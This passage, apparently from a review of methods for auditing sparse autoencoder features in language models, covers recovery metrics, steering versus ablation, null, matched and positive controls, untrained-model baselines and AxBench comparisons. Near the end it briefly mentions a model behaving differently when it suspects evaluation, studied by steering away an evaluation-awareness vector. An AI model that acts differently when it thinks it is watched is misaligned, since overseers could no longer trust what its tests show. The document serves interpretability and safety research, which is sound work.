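A feature counts as recovered if the absolute cosine between its true direction and the closest dictionary entry is at least 0.90, where 1 means they lie on the same line. The matched entry is causally inert if it never fires on 500 inputs that contain only that feature. Ablating the entry on those inputs changes nothing, because its activation is already zero.

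The abstract's figure of up to 77% inert features in the degraded SAE (17 of 22) counts the closest match for every represented feature, however poor the match, although the abstract calls these features "recovered". The text identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold, at 0.92. In the rerun with deterministic code, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 in the well-trained one. The degraded SAE had recovered only about a tenth of the 22 features in the original runs, so the original and rerun figures describe quite different dictionaries.

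The lower rates are still surprising, because the two inert matches in the well-trained SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. Both matches come from pairs of features that point in opposite directions, which a network can store on a single line if the two features rarely occur together.

Suppose feature A points along $(1,0)$ and feature B along $(-1,0)$, and the SAE has learned one entry for the line, $w = (1,0)$. An input containing A gives $h = (2,0)$, and the encoder's score for the entry is 2. An input containing B gives $h = (-2,0)$ and a score of −2, which ReLU sets to zero. The absolute cosine between B and the entry is exactly 1, yet the entry never fires for B. Steering still works in the other direction. Starting from $h = (0,0)$, a coefficient of −2 gives

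$$h' = (0,0) - 2\,(1,0) = (-2,0)$$

which is exactly the activation that B would have produced.

The well-trained SAE contains a real example. Entry 78 is the closest match for both feature 1 and feature 8, whose directions are nearly opposite (cosine −0.9998). It fires on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, so ablating it has no effect on feature 8. But steering along it with a negative sign raises feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changes the other outputs on average. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* therefore calls an entry read-inert for a feature if it never fires when the feature is present, and write-inert if pushing along it does not move the feature. Entry 78 is read-inert but not write-inert for feature 8, so it could be used to produce the feature by steering even though it would miss the feature entirely as a monitor.

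All five inert matches in the rerun have this cause. Requiring a positive cosine would have excluded them, so the problem lies largely in a matching rule that ignores sign. The test also checks only the closest entry, and another entry might fire for feature 8. A second cause, which is harder to screen out, is that an entry in a TopK SAE can point in the right direction and still score too low to be kept. The audit cites Chanin and colleagues for a related problem in language models called feature absorption, in which a feature fails to fire on texts that plainly contain its concept because more specific features fire in its place.

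The same audit tested GPT-2 Small, using the SAE and layer that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used. It covered 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography, with eight prompts about each concept and eight without it. Each concept's direction was the difference between the average activations on its two sets of prompts. Seven concepts had a matching entry, and one of the seven entries was inert.

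That one case shows that an inert match can occur in a language model's SAE, but it gives no useful estimate of how often. Even if the seven matches were a random sample, an exact 95% confidence interval for the inert rate would run from below 1% to about 58%. A match required a cosine of only 0.5, far below the toy model's 0.90, and "never fired" means only that the entry did not fire on the final token of any of eight prompts. A single entry was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that the estimated directions may also be poor. Across the seven matches, the median ratio of intended to unintended change under ablation was 1.63, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so it is unclear whether even the active entries had specific effects.

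### Discovery scores and steering effects

Researchers usually find candidate features with a discovery score, meaning any statistic that relates recorded activations to a behaviour. Examples include Cohen's d, correlations and the slope of a fitted line. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask whether such scores also reveal what an intervention would do.

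Discovery scores generally do not establish a causal effect. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal on natural text. One model outputs the first coordinate, $F(h) = h_1$, and another outputs the second, $F(h) = h_2$. Both models give the same output on every natural prompt, so every discovery score is the same for both. But adding 1 to the first coordinate raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second model's unchanged.

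Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Natural prompts move activations only in certain directions, and if an intervention has a component outside them, the recorded data do not determine the size or even the sign of its effect. With further assumptions about the model, the data could determine the effect. In their experiments, about 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. But they measured this in groups of at most eleven prompts, which can span only ten of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions in an activation, so almost any edit would lie mostly outside that span.

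Anyone with access to the model can get the missing information from gradients. Let $F$ be the log-probability of the correct answer and $\Delta(h)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activation. Guo and colleagues define the intervention's attribution as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = E[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)]$$

which is the average effect predicted by the model's local slope. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. They prove that the difference between this prediction and one from a fitted line has exactly three sources:

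- The line's slope across prompts may differ from the local slope. If $h$ is always −1 or 1 and $F(h) = h^3$, the line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient at each point is 3.
- The feature's activity may move together with other parts of the activation that the intervention leaves alone, as with the two equal coordinates.
- The size of the edit may vary with the model's sensitivity from prompt to prompt. This applies to ablation, which removes more where the feature is more active, but not to steering by a fixed amount.

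Guo and colleagues tested four models, each with one SAE, on tasks such as naming capitals, completing antonyms and doing arithmetic. The coefficient in the table is the slope of a line relating the output to the activation's component along the feature's direction at the prompt's last token. For features chosen for their large coefficients, the first column shows the coefficient divided by the measured effect of a small steering step. For features chosen by a separate importance test, the second column shows the coefficient divided by the gradient's prediction. The values in both columns are reciprocals of the medians reported in the paper.

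| Model | Coefficient ÷ measured steering effect | Coefficient ÷ gradient prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 130 | about 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 270 | about 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 400 | about 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 300 | about 31 |

The first column is so extreme partly because its features were chosen for the quantity in the numerator. The second column avoids this and still shows a gap of more than twentyfold. The coefficient was a very poor predictor of the steering effect under either selection.

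Among ablations that changed the output at all, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the coefficient. The fitted line used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that fired only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues counted each of these predictions as a miss, so the coefficient's low scores don't mean that it usually predicted the wrong direction.

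Gradients can also fail, as one of the paper's examples shows. Let an activation $h$ be 0 or 2 with equal probability, and let $F(h) = h^2/4$. Removing the activation lowers $F$ by 0 in the first case and by 1 in the second, an average drop of 0.5. The gradient predicts an average drop of 1, while the fitted line predicts exactly 0.5. In the experiments, the gradient predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly. But when Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration steered at ten times the maximum.

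### Comparison with random features

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) compared features associated with errors to random features in two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice datasets.

They first removed features that seemed to track the format of the question. Each question appeared with several prompt templates and answer orders, so the screens would remove a feature that fired mainly when the correct answer was labelled "A". Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed. They ranked these by how well each predicted errors and confidence, kept the top 300, and checked whether each feature's direction pointed towards the letter of the right answer or the strongest wrong one. That left 55 features.

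On held-out questions, the researchers set each feature to zero, set it to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. As controls, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features that were also active on the test questions. The margin in the table is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter.

| Tokens edited | Features | Interventions | Mean absolute change in margin | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
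|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or options | Selected | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Question or options | Random | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Final token | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Final token | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

When the edits covered the question or the options, the selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers and the random ones 0.058%. The difference of 0.132 percentage points has a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.257, so the selected features probably have more influence on wrong answers. But they also made 36 right answers wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones, so they are useless for repairing errors. Reporting only the correction rates could mislead readers, even though it is true that the selected features corrected wrong answers at three times the rate of random ones.

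At the final token, random features changed the margin more than the selected ones did. Without that comparison, readers could have mistaken the selected features' average change of 0.154 for evidence of a special role.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not match the selected and random features on how often they fire or how large the edits are. After adjustment for edit size, the selected features still moved the margin more than the random ones when the edits covered the options, but had no clear advantage when they covered the question. Such differences also matter in their test of another selection method, adapted from a hallucination detector called HalluSAE. Its features shifted the margin at the final token by 1.76 on average, over seven times as much as the random features, but did not correct detectably more answers. The median HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of instances, against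 about 0.13% for the random features, so it is unclear how much of the larger shift comes from choosing relevant features and how much from choosing features that fire often.

### Selecting features by their effect on outputs

SAE features may still be useful for steering, since these failures may partly reflect how researchers choose features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) credits Arad and colleagues with separating input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature describe the input side, so they can't be expected to identify good output features.

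Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested selecting features by their effect on output, using 90 SAEs they trained on three models. They measured how well the features steered. A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero.

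The selection method amplifies one feature at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens rises or falls. It then favours the features with the largest changes.

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected with Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
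| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both methods clearly beat using features without selection. The size of the second method's lead is less certain because Wang and colleagues divided the features into tiers, tested how well each tier steered, and kept the best one for each SAE. Some of the lead may therefore come from choosing the tier after seeing the results. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, while the model averages in the table imply gains of 13% to 41%. Selection makes steering much better, but even the best score is far below the maximum of 2, so steering is still unreliable.

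Across the 90 SAEs, label quality and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. SAEs with better labels thus tended to steer somewhat better, though this compares whole SAEs and not individual features. Wang and colleagues add that the relation vanishes for the most effective features, citing a correlation of −0.07 between label quality and the percentage improvement from selecting features. But an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so this result does not show that labels are irrelevant once researchers have chosen good features.

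Guo and colleagues' results also favour output-based measures. In 28 comparisons among candidate features, gradient-based attribution ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times. The importance test that had supplied the candidates did so three times, and the coefficient did so once. In every model and task, ablating sets of features chosen by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation. These are absolute effects, so they show that the features influenced the output, but not that it moved in a desired direction.

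Even a feature with a clear label and a real effect may be a poor choice for steering. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and compared how the model's output scores changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features tied to stable facts, such as the country a city belongs to, more often had organised effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Features involved in copying or applying a rule from the prompt had mostly scattered effects, which makes sense because the output depends on what the model is copying. The average effect of such a feature could be close to zero even if the model relies on it in every context.

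### Which claims the evidence permits

| Evidence | Claim it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A label with a high score | The texts that activate the feature tend to fit the description | Whether the feature fires on all such texts, and whether it affects the output |
| A high discovery score | The feature's activity goes with the behaviour on the tested prompts | Whether changing the feature changes the behaviour, and in which direction |
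| A high absolute cosine with a known direction | A dictionary entry lies along the same line | Whether the entry fires when the feature is present |
| A large gradient-based attribution | A small change to the feature should shift the output by about the predicted amount | Larger changes, and whether other features would do the same |
| Ablation with a larger effect than matched controls | The model relied on the feature on those prompts | Whether adding the feature elsewhere would produce the behaviour |
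| Steering with a larger effect than matched controls | Adding the direction has a specific effect at the tested strengths | Whether the model uses the feature when nobody intervenes |

Only the last two rows can support a control claim. The other four give reasons to run the tests in those rows. Neither test can replace the other, since entry 78 would pass a steering test for feature 8 but fail an ablation test. Using a feature as a monitor requires evidence that it fires when the concept is present, while steering with it requires a steering result at the intended sign and strength.

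## Which comparisons an audit needs

When a model refuses more often after a researcher steers its "refusal" feature, the feature may control refusal. But steering by the same amount in any direction might also raise refusals, as might steering any feature that fires as often. Each comparison in an audit rules out one of these other explanations. If a report mentions only "controls", readers have to guess which comparisons the researcher made.

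| Comparison | Rival explanation it excludes | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Any push of this length would change the behaviour | How the researchers sampled the directions, and at what length |
| Random active feature | Any feature in the dictionary would do the same | Which features were eligible, and on which texts they had to be active |
| Activity-matched feature | Any feature that fires this often and this strongly would do the same | Which quantities the researchers matched, how closely, and on which texts |
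| Shuffled labels | The search would find an equally good feature in meaningless data | What the researchers shuffled, and whether they reran the whole search |
| Untrained model | The result comes from the text or the architecture, not from training | How they randomised the weights, and whether they trained a new SAE |
| Positive control | The test would miss a real effect | What the known effect is, and how often the test detected it |
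| Simpler method | A prompt or a difference of means would work as well | How much data and tuning each method received |

Every comparison should also report the number of controls and the full distribution of their results. Suppose steering a feature raises refusals by 40 points, while steering 100 control features raises them by 1.2 points on average. That average could mean that all the controls lie close to 1.2, or that two reach 60 and the other 98 have no effect. In the second case, the dictionary contains at least two features that affect refusal more strongly than the one in the claim, and a reader couldn't tell this from the average alone.

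### Random directions and matched features

To draw a random direction, a researcher typically samples every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of the tested push. Such directions are a weak baseline because, in a space with many dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.04, so a random push of length 10 moves the activation by only about 0.4 along whatever direction later layers use for refusal.

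Features from the same dictionary are a harder comparison, because SAE training fits their directions to activations the model produces. At the final token, for example, the random active features in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study moved the answer more than the selected ones did. But a random feature may fire so rarely that editing it does almost nothing, which may have skewed that team's HalluSAE comparison. Activity matching avoids this problem by comparing each tested feature with others that have a similar firing rate and average activation on the same texts. A stricter match would also equalise the size of the disturbance each edit causes.

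Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, matched on other properties. They grouped features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, in Gemma-2-2B by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin". For prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed one state's groups, amplified another's, and counted how often the second state's capital appeared in the model's answer. They repeated this for characters and their authors, products and their founders, and paintings and their painters.

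Each swap had three random comparison sets with the same number of features in each layer, taken from outside all the concept groups. Another comparison set, chosen without using the labels, contained the features with the greatest estimated influence on the output, added until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups.

| Domain | Swaps | Labelled groups succeed | Random sets succeed | Influence-matched sets succeed |
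|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups beat the controls in every row, but the strongest control varies. For paintings, the labelled groups score 18.9% and the random sets 1.1%, but influential features without labels reach 7.1%, so a comparison with random sets alone would have exaggerated the lead. For products, the random sets are the stronger control. Birardi and Paulo also ran the same search for the best steering strength on the controls as on the labelled groups. Otherwise, the labelled groups would have had more attempts at success, and the table would partly have measured the number of attempts.

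### Shuffled labels

Researchers usually find a feature by searching a dictionary of thousands of candidates, and some candidates will seem to match the labels by chance, even in meaningless data. To measure how good a chance match can be, the researcher keeps the recorded activations, randomly shuffles the labels "refused" and "complied" among the prompts, reruns the entire search and records the best score. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of best scores that chance alone produces.

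Rerunning the whole search on shuffled outcomes sets a much higher bar than testing one feature chosen in advance. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched 24,576 features on 300 prompts. With shuffled outcomes, one feature chosen in advance would typically show a Cohen's d of about 0.1 in either direction, while the largest of the 24,576 would be around 0.6 if the scores behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution. Their top feature, with a d of 2.93, would pass easily even though ablating it did not repair the failures, so this check rules out only chance.

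Hewitt and Liang proposed a related check, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task. If the probe does well on both, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what the model represents.

Shuffling can also reveal that a score doesn't depend on the link it is supposed to test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example in which researchers fitted a linear map from one language model's activations to another's and accepted it if either of two scores exceeded 0.5. One score was $R^2$, which measures how well the map predicts activations on new text. The other was linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are. When they fitted the map to shuffled pairs of activations, the median $R^2$ fell from 0.82 to −0.04, but CKA stayed at 0.61 because its formula doesn't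 include the map. The shuffled map still met the acceptance rule in three of the four model pairs.

For each type of null control, the study lists what the null preserves and what it destroys. A random direction preserves only the number of dimensions. Shuffled pairs preserve the statistics of both sides but destroy the link between them, so they are much harder to distinguish from real pairs. This list is more informative than a count of controls, because adding more versions of an easy null doesn't make the test harder.

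### Enrichment and ablation

The SAE experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses null, matched and positive controls together, so it shows what each contributes. The researchers used two models from Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. They trained four TopK SAEs, one each for layers 4 and 8 of Pythia-160M and layers 8 and 16 of the larger Pythia-410M. They split the Wikipedia text into three parts for training the SAEs, naming the features and testing them, so no feature was tested on the text used to name it.

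They named each feature after the next token that its firing best predicted, using a score called enrichment:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{feature fires})}{P(\text{token})}$$

If "York" makes up 0.1% of all next tokens but 20% of those where the feature fires, the enrichment is 200. A feature passed if its enrichment exceeded 4.

Each configuration had four null controls: a random direction, the decoder direction of the most enriched feature with its coordinates scrambled, the same direction with noise added, and the live feature that fired least often. All 16 controls failed, with enrichments of at most 1.2.

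The nulls were weak, so the result is less clean than it looks. By Bayes' rule, enrichment also equals $P(\text{fires} \mid \text{token}) / P(\text{fires})$, so it can't exceed $1/P(\text{fires})$. The researchers treated the random, scrambled and noisy directions as firing whenever the activation had a positive component along them. A direction that is positive on half of all tokens can't have an enrichment above 2, whatever it represents, so it can't reach the threshold of 4. Nulls that fired as rarely as the real features would have been a fairer test. The researchers concede that the suite "tests little", because even the noisy copies lost almost all of the originals' enrichment, which ranged from 137 to 187. In an earlier run with a different definition of the concept, one noisy copy passed with a score of 69.

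The ablation test asks more of a feature. From each configuration the researchers took the 150 most enriched features and subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream. They then measured how much the model's prediction loss rose, meaning how much worse it predicted the next token. For a feature $f$ named after concept $C$, the score is

$$S_f = \frac{D_f}{\text{SE}(D_f)}, \qquad D_f = \Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{other}}$$

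where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in loss at positions where the concept comes next, $\Delta L_{\text{other}}$ is the rise everywhere else, and $\text{SE}(D_f)$ is the standard error of the difference between them. A feature counted as supported if $S_f$ exceeded 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Suppose ablation raises the loss by 0.30 at the concept's positions and by 0.02 elsewhere. With a standard error of 0.10, $S_f$ is 2.8 and the feature passes. With a standard error of 0.20, perhaps because the concept is rarer in the test text, $S_f$ is 1.4 and the same feature fails.

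Of the 600 features, 191 had concepts too rare in the test text to judge, and four had no suitable matched control. More than half of the 191 shared one concept, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in one article of the naming text and never in the test text. The ablation test supported 45% of the remaining 405 features, with a 95% interval from 29% to 58%. Counting the features with rare concepts as unsupported would lower the figure to 31%.

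Each tested feature had three matched controls from the same layer, with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different concepts. The researchers ablated each control and scored it on the tested feature's concept. Under a majority rule for the three controls, the share supported was 0.005, about two in 405. Each tested feature had only one attempt, so it is fairer to compare it with a single control, which gives a share of 0.02. The tested features passed far more often than the controls under both methods.

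Matching controls by overall activity doesn't rule out the possibility that ablating any feature active at the concept's positions would have the same effect. Subtracting a feature changes the activations only where it fires, and a control for a different concept probably seldom fires just before the tested concept. Suppose a concept occurs at 100 of 10,000 positions, and the tested feature and the control each fire 100 times. The tested feature might fire at 60 of the concept's positions and the control at one. Ablating the control can then hardly affect the other 99, except indirectly through attention. The comparison shows that a feature's overall activity doesn't explain the result. To rule out the other explanation, the controls would have to fire at the concept's positions as often as the tested feature does.

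### Positive controls and negative results

More than half of the enriched features failed the ablation test. Either they lack the effect their names suggest, or the test missed it. To find out how often the test misses real effects, the researchers ablated a direction that should certainly matter for each concept. They used the gradient of the concept's output score, which is the direction in activation space that raises the score fastest.

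| Configuration | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

A positive control has the wrong sign if ablating it harms predictions of the concept less than it harms other predictions. This happened for 93% of the controls at layer 8 of Pythia-410M. One possible reason is that ablation removes the activation's component along a direction even when that component is negative. If the gradient points along $(1,0)$ and the activation is $(-2,1)$, ablation gives $(0,1)$, which moves the activation towards the concept.

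The same test supported 42% of ordinary features in that configuration, so the 0.07 reflects at least partly a failure of the positive control and should not be read as the test's sensitivity. The 58% of features that failed there may have no specific effect, or the test may be unable to detect it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In the two Pythia-160M configurations, the positive controls had the right sign. The test detected 90% of these controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. If it misses features as often as it misses the controls, which are gradient directions, about 44% of the features have a specific effect (0.40 divided by 0.90). The true share could be higher, because a gradient is about as strong a direction as one can choose, and the test may miss weaker effects more often. The researchers note that the 90% also depends on their use of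 the controls' sign to decide which configurations to trust, because the same score determines both sign and detection.

The researchers also activated each feature where it was normally inactive and checked whether the model predicted the concept better. Of the 405 features, 65% passed this test, including 100 of the 222 that had failed under ablation, and 30% failed both tests. The activation test had no matched controls and wasn't the planned measure, so some of those 100 may have passed because of effects not specific to the feature. Still, the results are a good reason not to write "the feature has no causal role" after one failed ablation test. It is much more informative to write "We did not detect an effect of ablation, with a test that detects 79% of strong known effects."

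### Floors and ceilings

Even a sensitive test can't detect a change if the behaviour is already at its limit in that direction. An ablation can't lower the refusal rate of a model that never refuses (a floor effect), and no intervention can raise the rate of a model that refuses everything (a ceiling effect).

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how a comparison task the model already fails can distort the results. The study concerns attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, rather than SAE features, but ablating either requires the same safeguards. GPT-2 Small completed a repeated list of four words correctly 99.5% of the time but never added two small numbers correctly. If ablating a few heads lowered the copying score to 80%, the arithmetic score would stay at 0%, and the damage would look specific to copying even if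 the ablation had harmed everything the model does.

Huang therefore scored the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall even when the model is already wrong. The average log-probability was −0.83 for copying (a probability of about 0.44) and −7.44 for arithmetic (about 0.0006).

Huang used half of the copying prompts to pick the five heads whose individual ablation lowered the log-probability most. On the other half, ablating these heads lowered it by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this drop with the results for two sets of 1,000 random draws of five heads, one from the whole model and one matched by layer. The layer-matched draws excluded the five selected heads and never used the same head twice, which matters because three of the five selected heads were in the first layer.

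| Heads | Mean fall in log-probability | 5th to 95th percentile of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No random draw of heads from the whole model lowered the copying log-probability by as much as 0.412, so the selected heads clearly matter for copying. It is less clear that they matter specifically for copying, because ablating them also lowered the arithmetic log-probability by about 0.27. The difference between the tasks was 0.139, and about 8% of the random draws had a difference at least as large. In a larger run, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random draws had one at least as large. The smaller model DistilGPT2 did show a task-specific effect. If the study had measured accuracy instead of log-probability, the arithmetic score could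 not have fallen, and the heads in GPT-2 might have been mistaken for a mechanism specific to copying.

Controls can miss an error in the intervention itself because the same code produces them. Huang found such an error in an existing script, which zeroed a slice of the attention module's output after the module had mixed the heads together. None of the script's top five heads were in the corrected method's top five. To catch such errors, the study includes tests that check exactly which numbers the ablation changes.

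### Untrained models

A feature may have a convincing label because the model learned a concept, or because text is so regular that almost any network would preserve some of its structure. To separate these explanations, researchers train a second SAE on a model with the same architecture but random weights.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, first posted in January 2025) compares trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to random versions of the same models. Some random versions had weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and another used the models' actual weights from before training. For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 features, and the team scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the right tokens are marked. The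 scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones.

A further condition suggests why features from random networks can get good label scores. Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise at each occurrence, and the label scores fell almost to chance. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on that word, and such a feature is very easy to label. The team also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, whereas features in the random models stayed tied to one token or a few.

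Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score doesn't show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, but they don't rule out that SAEs do. They note that earlier researchers found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess games. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the input, whereas a meaningful word usually is.

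Later studies mostly agree, though some have found measures that distinguish trained models or SAEs from random or untrained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high label scores for a random GPT-2, but SAEs trained on it from different starting points did not learn the same features. Recurrence across training runs could therefore supplement label scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for the image model CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The established metric CKNNA rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones. Only TAPAScore and scores based on matching features to human annotations distinguished the trained SAEs from both alternatives.

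Randomising the dictionary instead of the model tests a slightly different rival hypothesis, that the SAE's training adds nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept key parts of each SAE at or near random values while training the rest. One such SAE explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and only 6% less than a fully trained SAE of the same design.

A random dictionary can also test whether a specific finding depends on the trained SAE. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect whether a model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The researchers then replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions, keeping the dictionary size and average number of active features the same. Detection worked just as well, with a z-score of −16.4 against −15.9 for the trained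 SAE. They concluded that their result is not evidence about SAE features, and declined to call it an "SAE signature". They also state that they drew only one random dictionary, which is enough to show that detection doesn't require a trained SAE, but not how much results vary between random dictionaries.

An untrained model is of little use as a control for steering because it predicts text so badly that it has no refusal or other behaviour to change. It is useful for auditing labels and other descriptive scores. A claim that a feature controls behaviour needs a comparison with random directions or matched features inside the trained model.

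### AxBench and simpler methods

The comparisons so far test whether a feature has an effect and whether that effect is specific. A comparison with prompting tests whether someone who wants the behaviour should use the feature or a prompt to get it.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared the main methods on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. For steering, the paper used the same graded score from 0 to 2 as Wang and colleagues. For detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

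| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Difference of means, the simplest way to get a direction, subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat SAE features at both detection and steering. Choosing SAE features with the same labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering at all, so a feature that matches a label may not have the corresponding effect on the model's output. The improved detection score is barely higher than that of a classifier that only counts words. When a paper presents a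 feature as a detector for an abstract concept, comparing it with a word-count classifier is a simple way to check whether the task required anything abstract.

Wu and colleagues cautioned that the poor SAE results partly reflect poor labels, since Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. *Steering LLMs?* followed this up in May 2026 using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". The researchers looked for SAE features whose firing best matched a tag, dropped features with little direct influence on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each site.

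Steering with these features in Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites, far above the original SAE results. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the two methods got nearly equal grades for including the concept. When the researchers steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the gain is unlikely to come from a more lenient judge.

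However, the claim to match LoRA compares scores on different targets. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE scores come from Stack Exchange tags, which seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the same tags. *Steering LLMs?* also describes AxBench as applying one steering strength to all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept.

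Labelled data helped a lot in one study and not at all in the other because the two studies used it differently. Wu and colleagues fixed the concept and looked for the feature that best detected it, so they had to accept a poor feature if the dictionary had nothing better. The newer pipeline ranked all pairs of features and tags and could discard any concept without a good match. Its results show that some SAE features steer well towards their labels, but not that someone with a particular concept in mind will find a feature for it.

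### An effect and the best way to get it

Neither study settles whether an individual feature controls a behaviour. Prompting scored 0.894 and SAE features 0.165, but this gap is not evidence against a specific effect, because a feature can beat every matched control and still work less well than prompting. Even if a feature outperformed prompting, a null control would be needed to check whether a random direction of the same length did so too.

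| Claim | Comparison it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing this feature has a specific effect on the behaviour | Matched features and random directions, under the same intervention | Controls that change the behaviour as much |
| This feature is the best way to change the behaviour | Prompting, difference of means and fine-tuning, each properly tuned | A simpler method that does better on the same concepts |

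*Steering LLMs?* accepts this division. It calls feature steering "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production, but values it as a causal test of whether a feature's label is right. For that test, it hardly matters if steering performs worse than prompting.

Researchers should include a simpler method in the comparison whenever they recommend a feature for practical use or claim that an SAE found something simpler methods would miss. They should also tune every method to a comparable degree. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others. A single untuned prompt would be a weak baseline for a feature tuned that way. For their prompting baseline, they had a language model write a prompt for each concept.

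Prompting isn't always a real substitute for steering. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Telling it in the prompt that this is not a test might well raise the suspicion they wanted to remove. A difference-of-means direction would be a sensible baseline there, since it changes the same activations without adding words to the prompt.

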